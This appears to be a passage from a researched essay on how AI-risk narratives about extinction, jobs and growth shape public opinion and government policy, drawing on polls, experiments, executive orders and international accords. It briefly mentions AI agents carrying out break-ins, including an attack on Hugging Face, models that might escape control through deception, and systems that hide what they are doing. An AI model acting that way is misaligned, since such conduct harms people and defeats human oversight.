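In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that talk of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. That is more modest than the article's title, and it leaves open another version of the critics' claim, that the two kinds of risk compete for limited resources. A reader can easily worry about both, but a regulator with ten inspectors who assigns three to catastrophic risks has seven left for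 biased hiring software. Research grants and hours of parliamentary debate are limited too. An experiment on readers can't test for this competition. Newspaper space is also limited, but existential threats took up so little of the coverage in the six-region study described earlier that they can't have crowded out much there.

### Other experiments with stories

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth proceeds, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

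Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, but the result was inconvenient for them because many people in their field had relied on the extinction message. Their explanations for the ranking are less certain than the ranking itself. Fear of nuclear war mobilised millions of people in the 1980s, although it too reminded them of death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombing of their own cities. If that explains the difference, the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 may have made the extinction message more persuasive than when they tested it.

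According to ITIF, Blue Rose's March survey showed people a political advertisement script that said "AI is projected to eliminate 75 percent of our jobs" within five years, then measured how far it moved them towards Democratic candidates. Even Amodei's warning covered only half of entry-level office jobs. A test like this can show that an exaggerated claim wins votes, but not how an accurate one would affect them.

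Believing a story about jobs may not change what people want from government. In three experiments from 2019, the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers how automation was affecting employment. They became more convinced that it threatened American jobs, but their views on welfare, trade and immigration stayed the same. Armin Granulo and colleagues (2026) found that people in Britain and America who read that AI would replace workers trusted democracy less, and were less willing to take part in political decisions about technology, than those who read that it would create jobs. This matters for the argument about gradual disempowerment, because if the story alone makes people withdraw from politics, they could start losing influence while they still have jobs.

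### Five headlines and five years

Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions immediately after people read the headlines, and such effects often fade. In 2006, political scientists randomized where and when the governor of Texas ran about $2 million of campaign advertising. The advertisements raised his support considerably, but the effect mostly disappeared within about a week.

How fast an effect fades determines what years of coverage can do. Suppose someone reads a batch of extinction headlines every week, and each batch raises their rating by 0.28 points, as in February 2024. If a fraction *f* of the accumulated effect fades each week, their rating eventually levels off, just after each batch, at

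0.28 ÷ *f*

points above where it started. If 90% fades each week, the long-run effect is 0.31, hardly more than that of a single batch. If 10% fades, it is 2.8, which would take most people to the top of a five-point scale. The real effect would be smaller than that, because the tenth batch rarely impresses anyone as much as the first. But the same result from a short experiment is compatible with a trivial effect of years of coverage and with a very large one.

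By 2024 members of the control group had probably seen the 2023 extinction statement in the news, and most had seen films about murderous machines. The experiment therefore measured the effect of five more headlines. It can't show what people would think if they had never encountered the story. Outside an experiment, people also hear the opposite view from friends and choose what to read.

Opinion trends cover longer periods, but their causes are harder to separate. Pew's largest one-year jump in concern, from 38% to 52%, came between its surveys of December 2022 and summer 2023. In those months millions of people first tried ChatGPT, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers, and the heads of the main AI companies signed the extinction statement. Any of these could have caused the jump, as could a change in Pew's wording, if there was one.

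Public debate can also change without anyone changing their mind. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from the two months after its release. The tone became more critical, mainly because newcomers to the conversation were more sceptical. Programmers and mathematicians had joined early and were mostly enthusiastic, while people who write for a living joined later and liked ChatGPT less. The early users still liked it, but a journalist following the debate on Twitter could easily have reported that the public was turning against it.

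The warnings of September 2026 were something like a natural experiment. Millions of people saw Coxon's posts, making the warnings one of the most widely read AI stories ever, but they had no visible effect on whether Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In Quinnipiac's polls, 55% thought so in March and 53% later in September. The warnings may have changed other opinions, such as how fast AI should develop.

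Better evidence would come from varying real news at random. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues did this for other subjects in a 2017 study, in which 48 mostly small American news outlets published articles on agreed topics at randomly chosen times. People wrote much more about a topic on social media in the week after the articles appeared, and the balance of opinion moved about two percentage points towards the articles' view. The same design would work for AI and show whether stories about extinction, jobs or cures change the opinions of people who haven't agreed to read them.

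### Worry, votes and use

Voters who expect AI to cause human extinction are only slightly more likely than other voters to treat it as a priority. In the survey Jain describes, 27% of voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of all voters, 25% expected extinction but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction named AI, compared with about 5% of everyone else.

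Some of these people may have picked "likely" without thinking much about it. Others may believe it but have no way to vote on it, because the candidates in their district say nothing about AI or agree on it. Someone who can't afford groceries may sensibly put prices first. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that Blue Rose found AI to be a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. This is consistent with Jain, since an issue can outrank all three and still come far behind the cost of living.

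People also keep using AI despite worrying about it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and that 27% use AI every day. Fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. It is consistent to worry about AI and still use it, because one person who gives up chatbots will not make extinction or mass unemployment any less likely, and may fall behind colleagues who keep using them.

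AI users support regulation, which would bind everyone, almost as much as people who avoid AI. In the summer of 2026, 63% of heavy users and 71% of non-users told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that the government was doing too little about AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But if only about one voter in 17 ranks AI among their top two issues, a politician who ignores this majority may lose very few votes.

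## How have these stories shaped policy?

Few Americans vote on AI, so their politicians are fairly free to choose which story to act on, or to repeat one and do nothing. They may also borrow a story to justify a decision they made for other reasons. Four questions help to show whether a story influenced a decision:

1. Did policymakers hear the story before they decided?
2. Does the official text define the problem as the story does?
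3. Does the decision match the story's remedy?
4. Could money, rivalry with another country or a recent incident explain the decision just as well?

A story can only have influenced a decision if it appeared in time. Political scientists call this kind of condition a "hoop test", which can rule a story out as a cause but can't show that it had an effect. Matching language is slightly better evidence, though a speechwriter can add it after the decision is made. The best evidence is a decision that would make little sense without the story.

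### America in 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out an old line in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman had been writing about extinction, so Blumenthal had turned an evolutionary warning into an economic one.

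The extinction statement followed two weeks later. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reprints its text, which reads "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Five months later, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) states that AI has "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril", and that the perils include fraud, discrimination, displaced workers and risks to national security.

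The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines the most worrying models partly by whether they could escape human control through deception, though it doesn't mention extinction. Companies that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model had to tell the government and share their safety tests. This rule was binding but much weaker than the licences Altman had proposed.

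The extinction story came before Biden's executive order on AI, which adopted some of the story's language and a little of its proposed remedy. Biden's staff had published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. That blueprint accounts for the order's passages on discrimination, but it accounts less well for the reporting rule because it was not about AI escaping control.

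A film may also have influenced Biden's executive order on AI. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, and "saw plenty more to worry about". Few accounts of a story reaching a decision-maker are this direct, but Reed was promoting the order at the time, and officials had been drafting it since at least July, the month the film came out.

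### The turn to growth and rivalry

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The 2024 Republican platform had promised this and named "human flourishing" as a goal for AI, so the human-growth story came before the decision. But Trump revoked 78 of Biden's executive actions that day, most of them unrelated to AI, so the change of president is enough to explain the revocation.

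Trump's replacement order, issued three days later and reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, made it American policy to maintain "global AI dominance in order to promote human flourishing", competitiveness and national security. The government's *AI Action Plan* website promises a "new Golden Age" to the winner of a global race. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump calls unchallenged technological dominance a "national security imperative". These texts combine the human-growth story with the story of rivalry between states.

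The measures fit both stories. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) counts nearly a hundred federal actions in the plan and announces the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Trump also ordered faster permits for data centres. When Congress refused to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, he tried to impose one by executive order, as *Dispatches* recounts.

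Chip exports are a better test of the stories' influence because they separate it from the influence of money. A government that believed it was in a race for dominance would keep its best chips away from its rival. In 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China in return for a share of the revenue, 15% for one model and later 25% for a more powerful one. Nvidia argued that such sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, so the decision doesn't clearly contradict the race story. But the payments suggest that income mattered as well.

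The story of an AI race can also become true because people believe it. *Why do we need social singularity?* gives the example of a solvent bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, if American officials speed up AI development because they believe China is racing, Chinese officials have a reason to speed up too, whatever they believed before.

### Ninety days become thirty

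In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from general release because it was so good at breaking into computers. Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May, but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

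Trump signed a weaker version of the order 12 days later. An earlier draft had asked companies to give the government access to advanced models 90 days before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the final order cut this to about a month. Early access is voluntary, and the order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out using the scheme to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

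Comparing the two drafts of the order is close to an experiment, since the president and the AI models were the same for both. The arrival of Mythos probably explains why there was an order, and industry pressure probably explains why it was so mild. A story could still have played a part, because a lobbyist may persuade officials by talking about China. The evolutionary warning had little influence on the order, which is about criminals and foreign adversaries who use AI to attack computers. The National Security Agency decides which models the order covers by testing how well they can hack.

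### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and in September people at OpenAI and Anthropic gave public warnings about AI. Trump replied on 14 September that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX" and part of a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Their willingness to take that risk is a reason to take their warnings more seriously, but Trump presented it as bad business sense.

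His reply was also a story with villains. Sacks had blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) argues that AI suits Trump's instincts unusually well because it offers him a race America is winning, enormous buildings, a rising stock market and experts who tell him no.

Fifteen days later Trump signed an accord on AI safety with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor to check them and a board committee to read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It leaves open the possibility of later making these steps law.

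The accord provides the outside auditor that Dario Amodei had asked for in his September essay, but not the limit on the pace of development. He also wanted agreements with authoritarian governments. The United States and China had just agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but Trump played down even that, saying "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed the accord and called it "a start". Some of the companies were already doing part of what they promised.

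The warnings came before the accord, which includes the part of their proposed remedy that costs companies least. But the accord also came five weeks before the midterm elections, when voters of both parties were fighting data centres in their towns. The break-ins, which were real events rather than stories, were probably a more important cause than the warnings, because similar warnings since 2023 had had no effect on Trump.

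On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). His science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

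Trump's preferred term for AI is almost the same as the title of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about how machines might destroy humanity. Trump likes the term because it sounds impressive, and the two uses have nothing else in common. Shared vocabulary is therefore poor evidence of influence unless the text also describes the same problem. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies still write "AI". On 4 December, Trump also said that the technology "might be too super" at times and called for a little care.

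On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that its purpose is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World" in the technology and to improve Americans' lives. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. Kupor used to be a partner in Marc Andreessen's investment firm, so the force has a member sympathetic to both the human-growth story and investors.

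By early November Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave America far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). In about two months he had gone from denying the danger to admitting some of it, but his remedy had hardly changed, since everything he asked of the companies was still voluntary.

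### Binding rules and declarations

The extinction story has influenced policy most clearly in Britain. In March 2023 the government promised a light, "pro-innovation" approach to AI. In late May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement, he announced a summit on AI safety. He quoted the statement in a speech the week before the summit opened at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including America and China, signed a declaration there that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

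Britain also wanted a role after leaving the European Union. That would explain why it held a summit on AI, but not why Sunak chose catastrophe as the subject. The government set up an institute to test advanced models, which is part of what people worried about extinction recommend, but it placed no limit on development.

A declaration costs its signatories little if they ignore it, so it helps to sort these measures by what happens to a company that breaks them:

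| Measure | What it asks of AI companies | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Openness about plans to measure and reduce risks | None |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Makers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Large developers must publish safety rules, follow them and report serious incidents | Up to $1 million for each violation |
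| Trump's June order (2026) | Early access for the government, if they agree | None |
| White House accord (2026) | Internal controls, an auditor, a board committee | None |
| Paris Call (2026) | Outside testing "where appropriate", alerts about serious incidents | None |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT and the extinction statement appeared. The proposal addressed present harms, such as biased hiring systems. Negotiators added the rules for the most powerful models in 2023. The law's preamble, which explains the rules, lists models that copy themselves or train other models as possible dangers. The language of the evolutionary story is therefore in a binding law, but only in its preamble.

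Binding rules also need someone to enforce them. Under SB 53, developers write their own safety standards, and Dispatches accuses OpenAI of releasing a coding model that didn't meet its own. PauseAI, a campaign group, demanded that California's attorney general investigate. A $1 million fine may not deter developers either, since Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes at its third-quarter pace.

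In 2026 European leaders talked more about building AI than restraining it. At a November meeting in Dublin, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe plans seven large computing centres for about €30 billion and needs at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). A blueprint from the EU's envoy for industrial AI would raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030, as EUbusiness reports in *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (2026).

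Europe's remedy is subsidy. This fits the human-growth story, but fear of depending on America and China explains it at least as well. The €30 billion is roughly a twentieth of what the four biggest American cloud companies are spending in 2026 alone.

America and China have both endorsed human control of AI, in different words. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", while China's account was that AI should stay "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks contains this.

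Fear of accidental nuclear war is enough to explain the new promise of "human control," even though the phrase sounds like an answer to the evolutionary warning. Nuclear powers have had that fear since long before anyone worried about superintelligence, and in 2024 Biden and Xi had already agreed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His proposal is closer to the remedy in the extinction statement than anything the United States has adopted, but he has no power to make countries act on it.

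Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but America, China, Google and Meta did not. The call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). In 2023, 28 countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, when AI was much weaker and AI agents had not yet attacked anyone. If frightening stories made governments sign declarations, more of them should have signed the Paris Call. Rivalry probably explains the difference, since America and China now have more to lose by promising restraint.

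### Warnings as evidence in court

On 12 November 2026 several nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

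A court order to halt development would be closer to the remedy proposed in the evolutionary warning than any government measure so far. Courts generally accept a party's own statements as evidence against it, so the companies would struggle to keep their own warnings out of evidence. But a chief executive's estimate that AI might kill everyone is an opinion about the future, and it proves only that the executive holds it. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law have also had to show that they lost money or property, and the predicted extinction has not yet caused any such loss. An organisation can sometimes count the resources it spent responding to a harmful practice as a loss, which may be the nonprofits' best route.

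A company's warning about its own technology can protect it in one lawsuit and hurt it in another. Basu reports that Anthropic warned investors in a leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that they weren't warned, but campaigners can also quote it. If lawsuits that use such warnings against companies succeed, lawyers will advise executives to stop talking about the dangers, and the public will hear less from the people best placed to see them.

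### Do imagined futures narrow the choices?

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that these stories mainly affect what governments fail to consider. They compared three manifestos, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and which expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity, from Andreessen, and from the Distributed AI Research Institute. They read each manifesto as presenting the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy, whether that is a global off switch, free markets or control by the communities AI affects.

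*Successor, Burden or Benefactor* finds similar assumptions in policy. The EU's law sorts uses of AI into risk categories in advance, as if the risks would stay the same wherever people used a system. Biden's computing threshold assumed that more computation meant more danger. The paper argues that governments neglect measures that respond to harm that has already happened, such as complaint procedures and compensation. It also suggests that officials try rules on a small scale and revise them as evidence comes in.

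The neglect of compensation is a real gap, but the argument that these stories present the future as fixed is weaker, because a warning that disaster will follow unless people act implies that they can prevent it. The EU's AI Act is also less rigid than claimed. It requires companies to monitor high-risk systems after selling them and lets the Commission add to the list of high-risk uses.

Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they can't say how the ideas reach policymakers. On the four questions, they have shown a match in language and little more. They cite a study by the political scientist Onur Bakiner of 302 responses to the draft AI Act, which found that companies, campaigners and others pictured AI in conflicting ways and often disagreed with the lawmakers. European officials evidently heard many stories at once. The American record also counts against the idea that a story commits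 governments to a policy, since Trump scrapped Biden's threshold less than 15 months after Biden introduced it.

Investment may lock governments into a story about AI. Another study they cite, of national AI plans in China, America, France and Germany, found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable. It argues that once a government has invested on that basis, it needs the investment to pay off. Something similar happened on 14 September 2026, when share prices slipped at the prospect of slower building, a drop that a president who promises growth can't easily ignore.

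They raise a harder objection to their own preference for learning from experience. Nuclear regulators improved their rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island, but if an AI system took over the world, nobody would be left to revise the rules. They reply that most AI failures so far have been small and visible, so regulators can improve safeguards before the stakes get that high. This works only if small failures resemble the large one, which makes it a good approach to biased hiring software but an uncertain one for AI systems that hide what they are doing.

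### The remedies governments leave out

Each story directs attention to some remedies and away from others:

| Story | Remedies it favours | Nearest things governments have done | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary warning | Limits on development, treaties | Testing institutes, reporting rules | Income for people who lose their jobs; cures that come later |
| Economic burden | Income support, taxes on AI's owners, limits on borrowing | Retraining, studies, promises about electricity bills | Loss of control over AI |
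| Human growth | Subsidies, quick permits, few rules | The Genesis Mission, European computing centres | Who pays if the benefits don't arrive |

The table omits the hopeful version of the evolutionary story because no government has adopted it. Its influence would also be hard to detect, because making way for AI mostly requires governments to do nothing, and they may do nothing for many other reasons.

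The fear of job losses is the most widely shared of these stories, yet it has led to the least policy. In his order, Biden asked officials to study AI's effect on workers. Trump's 2025 plan offered retraining and a research centre on the same subject. Neither president proposed an income floor like the one the automation commission recommended in 1966.

Governments responding to frightening stories about AI have been readier to test models than to replace lost wages, partly because unemployment is still low and partly because testing costs far less. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost more than $3 trillion a year, nearly half of current federal spending. Britain set aside £100 million for the taskforce that became its testing institute.

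Complaints about electricity have had more influence on policy. Residents near data centres objected to rising bills, and by March 2026 Trump's proposals included protecting them from price rises, according to Dispatches. In September he announced that AI companies had agreed to give more money to local schools or help reduce energy costs, NPR reports. The complaints came before the policy, and both its language and its remedy matched them. The coming elections help explain why Trump listened, but voters raised the issue. They could point to their bills, and companies, not the government, would pay for the remedy.
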